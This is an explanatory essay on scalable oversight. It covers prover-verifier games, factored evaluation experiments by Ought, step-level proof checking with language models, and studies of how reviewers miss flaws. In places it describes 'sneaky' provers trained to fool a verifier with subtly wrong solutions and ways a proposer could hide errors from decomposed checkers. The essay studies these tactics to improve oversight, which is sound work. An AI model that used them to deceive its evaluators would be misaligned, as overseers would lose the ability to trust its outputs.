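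Training seems to help models recombine what they know. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, and with combinations of a shape they had never seen, though some shapes stayed difficult. This is modest evidence for William_S's hope that shortcuts carry over to larger problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training.

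Problems that need a new strategy, which are the cases most like Ramanujan's, are much harder. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on polygon-rotation problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13 per cent, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the familiar method no longer worked. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in the models they trained.

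A teacher can supply the missing strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement to consolidate what the model learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. But the teacher must already know the strategy, so the method combines reinforcement with imitation.

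This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce ideas it could already reach, though it can add new ones when training rewards progress towards them. Wen and colleagues note that most of these studies use models of at most 32 billion parameters because training is expensive, so the results may understate what much larger runs can produce.

### Right answers with unreadable arguments

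*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that most current training with verifiable rewards does not directly supervise the written reasoning, so a correct answer earns the same reward whatever reasoning the model writes before it.

Wen and colleagues argue that such training still favours correct reasoning, because correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's solutions use correct reasoning and 90 per cent of those reach the right answer, while only 20 per cent of the faulty solutions do. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Correctly reasoned solutions average more than this and faulty ones less, so training makes correct reasoning more common. Even so, about a third of the rewarded solutions (0.14 out of 0.41) are faulty.

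Sound reasoning can also be very hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples. It did very well on competition mathematics, but it wrote poorly and mixed languages.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured how rewarding a model only for correct answers affects the people who judge its solutions. They trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People with 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would have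 been most useful.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

To keep solutions legible, meaning easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The large model, the prover, receives either a helpful or a sneaky role before each problem. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with an incorrect one in the sneaky role.

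Each round starts with a fresh verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones written by earlier provers. The prover then trains against it. This training aims to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and that no similar model can fool. The small verifier represents a human judge, who will also be less capable than the system under review.

In an early round, one high-scoring wrong solution to a problem about lemonade rambled about what lemonade is and why people sell it. By a later round, the errors were much harder to see. In one problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution was clearly laid out, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and put each flatmate's share at $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are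 enough and each should pay $75.

The method worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

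In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and many more of them were correct. This is encouraging because no human had graded anything during training. The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People caught fewer of the errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

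The helpful prover solved more problems than the model it started from, but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap between the two provers a legibility tax.

The method requires known correct answers to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. When the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant improvement in people's judgements, although this result also comes from the flawed pilot. A proposer in Ramanujan's position would have only the evaluator's verdict to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to write checkable solutions where answers are known might keep doing so where they aren't, but they trained on a single set of problems and didn't test this.

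They also suspect that the tax comes partly from requiring the prover to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, since pressure to be clear may get in the way of solving the problem. One model could instead find the answer by any method, and a second could turn its working into a clear justification. Like the two-minute proof in Harth's example, that justification might be written after the fact and be unrelated to how the first model reached its answer. This is fine for a theorem, where a valid proof is enough, but someone evaluating a transit plan would also want to know why the first model chose it, and the second model's account might leave that out.

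## Checking an argument one step at a time

Once a proposer has written a proof, the evaluator must check whether it is valid. Harth uses an exercise from a linear algebra textbook to show how little each checker may need to know. The exercise is to prove that no operator T on R^7 makes T² + T + I nilpotent. R^7 is the space of vectors with seven real coordinates, and an operator turns each vector into another in a way that respects addition and scaling. The operator I leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero.

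The proof starts from the theorem that every operator T on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue. So there are a real number λ and a nonzero vector v, called an eigenvector, such that Tv = λv. Applying T² + T + I to v therefore multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1. That equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which is always positive, so applying T² + T + I repeatedly never turns v into zero.

Harth splits the proof into seven claims:

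| Claim | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| 1. T has a real eigenvalue λ with a nonzero eigenvector v | A theorem to look up |
| 2. (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v | The concepts of operator and eigenvector |
| 3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| 4. Call the right-hand side of claim 3 α. Then α > 0 | School algebra, more or less |
| 5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that (T² + T + I)v = αv > 0 | Ease with equations |
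| 6. Claim 5 implies that (T² + T + I)^k v = α^k v > 0 for every k | School algebra, more or less |
| 7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent | The concept of nilpotence |

Someone who has never heard of a vector space can check claim 3 by multiplying out the bracket. To check claim 1, she has to find the theorem and see that seven is odd, but she doesn't have to understand why the theorem holds. Claim 6 takes a little more than algebra, because it relies on the fact that scaling a vector by α also scales the operator's output by α. She needs someone to explain the field's concepts only for claims 2 and 7.

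Claims 5 and 6 make the same mistake. The product αv is a vector in R^7, so it can't be greater or less than zero. Harth's original proof correctly has "not equal to zero". A checker who sees only claim 5 can't tell that v is a vector, and if she takes it for a positive number, the claim looks fine. The corrected claim also requires v to be nonzero, which comes from claim 1, but claim 5 cites only claims 2 to 4. A strict checker might therefore reject a sound proof. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because claim 7 requires only that the result be nonzero, but a proposer could hide a real error in the same way.

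Harth also gives a better arrangement, in which the three main claims are that T has an eigenvector v, that there is a positive number α with (T² + T + I)v = αv, and that these two facts imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent. Claims 2 to 5 of the old list become subclaims of the claim about α, and claim 6 becomes a subclaim of the final inference. The result is a claim tree, an argument written as a main claim supported by subclaims, down to statements that someone can check directly. Whoever checks the final inference needs to know that α is positive, but not how anyone found α.

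### Why a finished argument is easier to split up

Writing down these claims is easy for someone who has the proof, but finding them is much harder. Harth explains why by comparing a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both split up problems, as people do whenever they think about something difficult. But the person working alone can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer helps her ask a better question. The person with an hour can switch only a few times. Harth calls this the alternating problem.

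In Harth's rough model, each answer adds a fraction c to the understanding a person already has, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If c is one half, someone with time for 20 questions multiplies her understanding by about 3,300. Someone who learns only a thousandth as much from each question overtakes her after about 16,000 questions and can keep going. Harth acknowledges that real progress is much less smooth. The person with an hour could ask the tree what to ask next, but he argues that finding the perfect question is about as hard as solving the problem.

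He calls the other difficulty the translation problem. People in the tree can communicate only in text. If a branch works for a total of 1,000 hours, the person above it gets a written answer but not the understanding she would have gained by doing the work herself. The branch may also leave out something that mattered more than her question. If she wants advice on what to do next, she has to write down everything she has found out so far.

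A proposer that supplies the whole argument removes the alternating problem, because it has already found the subclaims. Few people who have never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes would think to ask whether any finite list of primes lets you construct a new one, but once they have that subclaim, they can easily see why it would prove the claim. If a claim has a million possible explanations and only one is easy, a person who tries a hundred at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, while a proposer can supply it directly.

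Part of the translation problem remains, because the proposer still has to put its argument into text and the checkers have little time to learn unfamiliar concepts. Harth thinks this matters less for checking, since following an argument seems to take only a limited set of skills. His view has support from formal logic, where a few primitive operations are enough to build every proof in a system.

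Harth's predictions reflect this difference. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to show that a tree of people new to a subject, each working for at most 30 minutes, could do something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. In debate, a related scheme, one model defends an answer while another picks out the claim it thinks the judge should check. But Harth gave about an 80 per cent chance that debate would not fail for fundamental reasons, though he added that this figure was inflated because practical problems might make debate fail first.

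### When the separate verdicts add up

In debate, the judge may need to check only one of the seven claims. A decomposed evaluator can verify the whole proof only if checkers cover every claim, the claims together imply the conclusion, and each term keeps the same meaning throughout.

Harth makes the inference a claim of its own, like claim 7, so if the conclusion is false, at least one claim in the list must be false. If that claim has subclaims, at least one of them must also be false, and so on down to a false claim that a checker examines directly. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, also require that claims never support one another in a circle, because every inference in a circular argument could be valid without proving anything.

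Harth points out that a statement is more than a string of symbols, since nobody can judge "y = a · b" without knowing what the letters stand for. The meaning of ordinary words can also be unclear. Suppose one checker takes "positive" to mean "zero or more" and passes the claim that α is positive. Another takes it to mean "more than zero" and passes the inference from a positive α to the conclusion. Both are right on their own reading, but the argument would fail if α were zero.

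Harth writes d(s) for how hard a given person finds it to verify claim s, on a scale where 1 is the hardest she can manage. A claim tree is then as hard as the hardest claim at the bottom of it, and she can check an argument for the conclusion if

min over trees (max over bottom claims s of d(s)) ≤ 1.

This formula ignores the length of the argument, which matters once checkers make mistakes. Suppose that each checker wrongly fails a sound step one time in twenty, independently of the others, and that the evaluator accepts a proof only if every step passes. A sound proof with seven steps then gets through 70 per cent of the time (0.95^7), and one with 50 steps only 8 per cent of the time. The rule protects well against false acceptance (passing a bad candidate) but causes a lot of false rejection (turning down a good one). Taking the majority verdict of three checkers per step would raise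 the 50-step proof's chance to about 70 per cent, provided that the checkers don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### Judges who could read 650 characters

In Ought's first experiments with factored evaluation, in 2019, the judge had to work out what to ask, rather than check a finished argument. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a talk from that year, gives the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert recommends it, another warns against it, and she can't tell which to believe. But she can ask both experts which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, then read the posts to see whose list is more accurate. If the answers to a subquestion are still too hard to judge, she can break that judgement into smaller questions.

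In the experiments, Ought created the gap in knowledge artificially. A typical question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to trick her, could read all of it and gave her competing answers. Neither could lie about what the review said or where a quotation appeared in it, so she could rely only on quotations.

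The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between two expert answers, again with up to six questions. A line of questioning ended when a judge chose without asking anything further. If every judge used all six questions, the first judge and the next three levels would require 259 judges in total.

Ought published no accuracy figure for these experiments and reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. One extreme tree ran for more than two months and took 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, without reaching an answer. To get trees to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This saves a lot of work but leaves most of the claims unchecked, so the result depends on the honest expert choosing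 the right branch.

Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing to win, but many of the strategies were tailored to the rules of the game or to Pitchfork reviews. Ought's staff also struggled to come up with better ones. One of the more promising ideas was to have the experts write a complete hierarchical argument for each answer at the start, and then check the two arguments. This leaves the experts to split up the question, an approach that Harth's analysis broadly supports.

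### One step of an argument about a film

Ought's 2020 experiment took this approach. For each of 51 reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert, an expert read the full text and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals.

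Each tree had three versions. Depth 0 was the claim alone, depth 1 added quotations for and against it, and depth 2 put subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Participants saw one step at a time, without the review or the rest of the tree. Some had to say how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations. Others had to assume the subclaims were true and say how likely that made the main claim. At least four people judged each step in the 49 trees that Ought analysed, and there were 2,722 judgements in all.

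Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. To score a step, it compared a percentile of the participants' estimates with a threshold. It chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of acceptances correct.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
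|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

At depth 0, participants were guessing. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. Accuracy at the greater depths was somewhat better than the 0.51 that rejecting every claim would give. But the sample was small, the settings were chosen to suit it, and Ought said that its results don't show whether depth 2 differs significantly from depth 1.

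Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they thought most claims were probably true, even the false ones. The best setting at depth 2 therefore took the first percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, and failed the step if this was below 23 per cent. This meant one very sceptical participant could make a whole tree fail. Using the median estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent instead reduced accuracy to 0.55. The difference between true and false claims is clearer in the weakest steps. At the 25th percentile, nine trees for false claims had a step rated below 25 per cent, compared with one tree for a true claim.

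In some of the false acceptances, the subclaims didn't establish the main claim. In one tree, the main claim was that the critic was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there is no quotation for missing evidence. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances that Ought examined.

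Another tree relied on a shift in meaning to claim that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the critic meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review would know this, since it mentions that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit it into 200 characters.

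Scattered evidence also led to false rejections. One review describes humiliation after humiliation until the heroine snaps. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the critic admired the film, but no single sentence does. Ought expected larger trees to help in such cases. In eight of the 12 false rejections it examined, mistakes by the expert who wrote the claim or the tree also played a large part.

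Ought listed several reasons for caution. Its employees wrote the claims and trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims stayed close to the text. Some judges at depth 2 could see more characters than those at depth 1, and some people judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded them if they reported that this had influenced them. The experiment gives modest evidence that people without context can detect some bad steps, but little evidence about how they would do on arguments as long or as unfamiliar as those a strong proposer might write.

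### Language models as checkers

Language models can now do the checkers' work, which makes it possible to try much longer arguments. An independent researcher, Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians had met in their own research. Eleven proofs were valid and ten were flawed. Sun's system expands each step in more detail and records whether each fact it uses comes from the proof, from outside literature or from trivial background knowledge. It accepts the proof only if it can verify every step. To count as catching a flaw, a method had to identify a faulty step as well as reject the proof. These are averages over three runs:

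| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flaws missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 1 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's system | 8 | 0 |

Both step-by-step methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, compared with about 16 for the better whole-proof method. Compared with plain sentence-by-sentence reading, recording the sources of each fact caught one more flaw but also rejected one more valid proof. Recording sources is therefore better if accepting a flawed proof is worse than rejecting a valid one, which is probably the case for a training signal.

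But the sample is tiny. Sun also found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when he asked it to look for flaws in the whole proof. He suspected that it had learned from public discussion of these problems, which would make it a poor comparison, but it's still possible that a better prompt would do as much as splitting up the proof.

Most of the valid proofs that Sun's system rejected depended on conventions that experts leave unstated. In one proof, the step involved a certain kind of group that specialists assume is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, although the general definition doesn't guarantee this. Checking the step required knowing what the term meant in that field, which the step itself didn't state.

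Barkallah and colleagues address this by putting the context into each step. A model first rewrites the proof as blocks, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. Another call to the model then checks each block, assuming the blocks it relies on are correct. If no block is longer than L and blocks are nested at most D levels deep, the text needed for one check is at most proportional to L(L + D + 1). This limit doesn't grow with the number of blocks, so a longer proof needs more checks without making each check harder.

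In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later block treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the error when it had the two statements side by side.

On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, Barkallah and colleagues' step-by-step method found about as many errors as a model reading the whole solution, roughly 90 per cent after eight runs, but raised 28 per cent fewer false alarms per solution. On 16 research-level proofs with 24 errors that referees had identified, a single run found 66 per cent of the errors, while whole-proof reading found 54 per cent. About three-quarters of each method's complaints were correct. The step-by-step method also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected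 mistakes, but both methods missed around 40 per cent of the known errors after eight runs.

They then removed parts of the method to find out what made the difference. Checking each original step with only the problem statement for context did worst. The checker did better when it could see the full solution while judging each step, but it needed six runs, or about 56 calls to the model, to find as many errors as reading the whole proof found in one call. So splitting up the work doesn't account for the improvement by itself, and writing out the premises of each step seems to matter more.

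The final verdict did not rest only on local checks, because a last call to the model reviewed the complaints about individual blocks, graded every original step again and could add errors that the earlier checks had missed. When the researchers had this call accept the complaints unchanged, the method did worse than reading the whole proof. This result is less encouraging for decomposed evaluation, because the best version still relied on a model that could look at the whole solution.

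*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from step-based judging. In the approach it tested, the model puts separators between the steps of a proof, evaluates each step independently and combines the verdicts. Missing premises may help explain the result, since adding separators doesn't supply them.

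Mahdavi and colleagues also give a reason to distrust small differences in accuracy. On one popular set of proofs, they tried a rule that marks a proof wrong if the problem contains the word "triangle", right if the proof contains a line of three dashes, and wrong otherwise. The rule was 65 per cent accurate and beat two language models. Models often get geometry wrong, and the stronger models in that collection tended to separate sections with dashes.

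Translating each step into a language that a computer can check would give firmer verdicts. *StepProof* (2025) reports that translating grade-school mathematics solutions one step at a time, rather than all at once, raised the share that passed on the first attempt by 15.1 per cent, to 6.1 per cent. At that rate, the translation was still much too unreliable to judge informal arguments.

### Separate criteria for answers without proofs

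An evaluator can judge a transit plan one criterion at a time, even though the plan has no proof to divide into steps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for its main results because of halo effects, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion. Psychologists have documented these effects in human ratings since 1920, and researchers have found similar ones in language models. An evaluator who sees only the question about cost is less likely to be swayed by the rest of the plan.

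Models can match experts fairly well when judging separate criteria. *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional reasoning tasks, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 101 of the tasks, it reports a kappa of 0.60 between the model o4-mini and experts, and 0.59 between one expert and another. The model therefore agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other, although the experts disagreed quite often.

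*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares model judges with experts on 100 samples. When experts thought an answer failed a criterion, the models agreed 89 to 98 per cent of the time. The models were stricter than the experts about what counted as meeting a criterion, perhaps because they gave less credit for partial success. As with Sun's proofs, they were more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work.

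*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that defining the judging criteria more precisely made model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. A majority vote among checkers removes independent mistakes, but if they all misread a criterion in the same way, they will agree on the wrong verdict.

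## Finding the flaw is itself a search

A proposer saves the evaluator from searching for an answer, but the evaluator still has to search the proposed answer for any flaws. One error is enough to reject an argument. If a checker can point to a step and show why it fails, nobody has to read the rest, and a second person can confirm the error without knowing how the first one found it. Accepting an argument takes more work, because every step has to hold. Someone who has read 49 steps of a 50-step proof and found nothing wrong still doesn't know whether the proof is valid.

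### The same proof in two dimensions

A small change to the seven-claim proof about R^7 shows how easy a flaw is to miss. Suppose the theorem is now that no operator T on R^2, the ordinary plane, makes T² + T + I nilpotent. The proof keeps the same seven claims, with claims 5 and 6 corrected to "not equal to zero". None of the claims mentions the number of dimensions, so the proof reads exactly as before.

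The new theorem is false. Let T rotate the plane by 120°. For any v, the vectors v, Tv and T²v have the same length and point 120° apart, so they add up to zero. T² + T + I therefore sends every vector to zero, which makes it nilpotent.

Only claim 1 fails. It gives T a real eigenvalue, but this rotation changes the direction of every nonzero vector, so T has no eigenvector. The other six claims are about what follows if λ and v exist, and all are still correct. A checker who gets one of those six will correctly pass it.

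If the evaluator sends out every claim, whoever gets claim 1 may look up the theorem it relies on and see that the theorem requires an odd number of dimensions. But a proposer could drop the word "real" and cite another theorem, that every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvalue. A checker with little context might accept this. The eigenvalue is then λ = −½ + (√3/2)i, and the error moves to claim 4, because (λ + ½)² + ¾ is now zero. Whoever checks claim 4 will probably assume that λ is real and pass it. Each claim is true as its own checker reads it, so nobody finds the flaw.

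Another approach is to ignore the proof and look for a counterexample. Rotating by 90° doesn't work, because T² + T + I then equals T, which isn't nilpotent. If the matrix of T has rows (a, b) and (c, d), T is a counterexample exactly when a + d = −1 and ad − bc = 1. Someone who fills in the four entries with random decimals will practically never satisfy both equations. But of the 81 matrices with entries −1, 0 or 1, four are counterexamples, including the one with rows (0, −1) and (1, −1). Finding one is easy for a person who thinks of trying small integers, and confirming it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

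An experienced mathematician might instead ask where the proof uses the number of dimensions. A proof that never used it would work in every dimension, and only claim 1 could use it. That question leads straight to the flaw, but it isn't one of the seven claims, so somebody has to think of it. William_S's idea of training a model to propose useful information would apply here too, since a model could learn to propose places to look.

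### Missed flaws and false alarms

Suppose an argument has n steps, one of which is wrong, and a checker examines k of them at random. If she always recognises a bad step when she examines it, she finds the flaw with probability k/n. Ten checks on a 50-step argument find it 20 per cent of the time, and she needs 45 checks to reach 90 per cent. Sampling works better when more steps are wrong. With five bad steps among the 50, ten checks find at least one 69 per cent of the time. Stronger proposers will probably leave fewer errors, which makes sampling less useful.

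Checking every step avoids this but leads the evaluator to reject many sound arguments. Even if checkers wrongly flag only 2 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound 50-step argument gets one false flag on average, and the evaluator rejects about 64 per cent of such arguments (1 − 0.98^50).

A second checker can review the alarms. This should be easier than finding errors, because a critique gives her a specific place to look and a reason to assess. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike uses the example of a large codebase. People are bad at finding all the bugs in it, but they can confirm a bug fairly easily if someone shows them the line and an input that triggers it.

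Suppose that the first checkers catch a bad step 90 per cent of the time. The second checker upholds 95 per cent of correct alarms and dismisses 90 per cent of false ones. For 50-step arguments with at most one flaw, the results are:

| Rule | Sound arguments rejected | Flawed arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reject on any alarm | 64% | 4% |
| Reject only if a second checker upholds an alarm | 10% | 13% |

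The review removes most false rejections but more than triples false acceptances. Part of this increase comes from real errors that the second checker dismisses, and the rest comes from flawed arguments that the evaluator used to reject only because someone had mistakenly flagged a sound step. The review also can't catch a flaw that nobody flagged.

Even confirming a bug can be hard. Leike discussed a case in which showing that a bug exists requires a complicated test, which may have bugs of its own. A person might then need another assistant to check the test.

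### Flaws that are in no step

Some arguments fail because of something they leave out. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked mathematical experts to mark every step of AI-written olympiad proofs as correct or incorrect. When a proof forgets a case, there is "no concrete step to mark", so they told the experts to mark the last step as incorrect.

That rule works for annotators who read the whole proof, but a checker who sees only the last step may have no reason to suspect that a case is missing. The annotators' instructions contain a toy example that shows how easy a missing case is to overlook. In the example, a proof about all real numbers has one case for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. The stated mistake is that the first case covers only whole numbers, but the two cases also leave out zero, which the instructions don't mention. The researchers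 may have simplified the example on purpose.

Pandit and colleagues found similar gaps in real proofs. In one olympiad solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into a whole part and a remainder, then dealt only with odd whole parts and large remainders. The annotators noticed that it had left out even whole parts with small remainders. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but had proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model tested as a checker, accepted both steps.

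One remedy is to require a separate claim that the cases cover everything, so that an omission becomes a specific false statement that someone can check. For example, a checker given the claim "every real number is positive or negative" can refute it by thinking of zero.

This is harder to do for a transit plan. "These are all the groups of riders that the plan serves badly" is also a coverage claim, but checking it means searching for another group, such as night-shift workers. Medical reviewers, like the judges in Ought's experiment with film reviews, have trouble noticing omissions. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

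Reporting checklists tell reviewers what ought to be in a report, but a Cochrane review of research on training peer reviewers found that emails reminding reviewers to use them probably have little or no effect on how complete the published reports are. That evidence comes from two studies with 421 manuscripts, and it concerns reminders to busy people. A decomposed evaluator could turn every checklist item into a question that someone has to answer, but it would still miss anything the checklist's author hadn't thought of.

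### How many planted errors reviewers find

To measure how well experts find flaws, researchers have planted flaws in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none spotted more than five. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses they found.

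Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a trial of 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. A short training course had only a slight effect.

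Reviewers may miss some errors because they stop looking once they have found one good reason to reject a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40 per cent of the rest.

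Reviewers could be quite good at rejecting very bad papers and still be poor at catching a single serious flaw. Finding 2.58 of nine errors is a detection rate of about 29 per cent per error. If reviewers found each error independently at that rate, 95 per cent of them would find at least one of the nine and have grounds to object. But if the paper contained only one of these errors, 71 per cent would miss it.

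If reviewers found errors independently, as assumed above, five of them would together find a given error 82 per cent of the time. But some errors are much harder to notice than others, so additional reviewers will often report the same easy ones. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to expect reviewers to detect most major errors, particularly those about a study's context. A checker who sees one step at a time has even less of that context.

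### Mathematicians and a proof that stood for eleven years

Even mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, though proofs are more tightly connected than the arguments in most medical papers. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Their answers differed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because they could point to something wrong, while the others knew only that they hadn't found anything.

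Some of the disagreement may have been about standards. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians were divided over one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the more typical proofs were valid. This is some evidence that mathematicians share a standard, but weaker evidence that they notice errors, since the consensus was about proofs they accepted.

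In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found the flaw. At one point, Kempe swaps colours along two chains of countries. Either swap is fine by itself, but Heawood drew a map on which making both swaps gives two neighbours the same colour. Someone checking each swap separately would have passed both. The theorem itself is true, and a computer-assisted proof followed in 1976.

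A more recent measurement comes from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Thirteen judges, all former competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists for their national teams, graded 5,062 AI-written proofs. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who gave the same verdict 90.4 per cent of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then

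0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives an error rate of about 5 per cent.

Judges probably miss flaws more often than that figure suggests. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and only about 57 per cent of the proofs were flawed. If every disagreement came from an overlooked error, each judge would have missed about 9 per cent of the flawed proofs. The calculation also assumes that judges don't miss the same flaws. We can't check this from the agreement rate, because two judges who both overlook a subtle error will agree, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

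### Critics that write critiques

The proposer can't be relied on to point out its own gaps. Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 incorrect solutions, out of more than 1,700, in which the model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem. All but five came from OpenAI's o3. A separate critic, which may be another copy of the same model, can search for the flaws instead.

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to write critiques of summaries and showed the critiques to people who were looking for flaws. Leike said in his talk that some of the summaries were written by a model, some by people, and some by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw. The critiques helped people find more flaws in all three kinds.

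The paper also distinguishes three abilities: producing a good answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and writing a critique that helps a person see what is wrong. A model may be able to tell that a summary is bad but not explain why. The measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they couldn't or didn't put into critiques. This matters for a decomposed evaluator because a second checker who is told only that an answer is bad has to either trust that verdict or search for the flaw herself.

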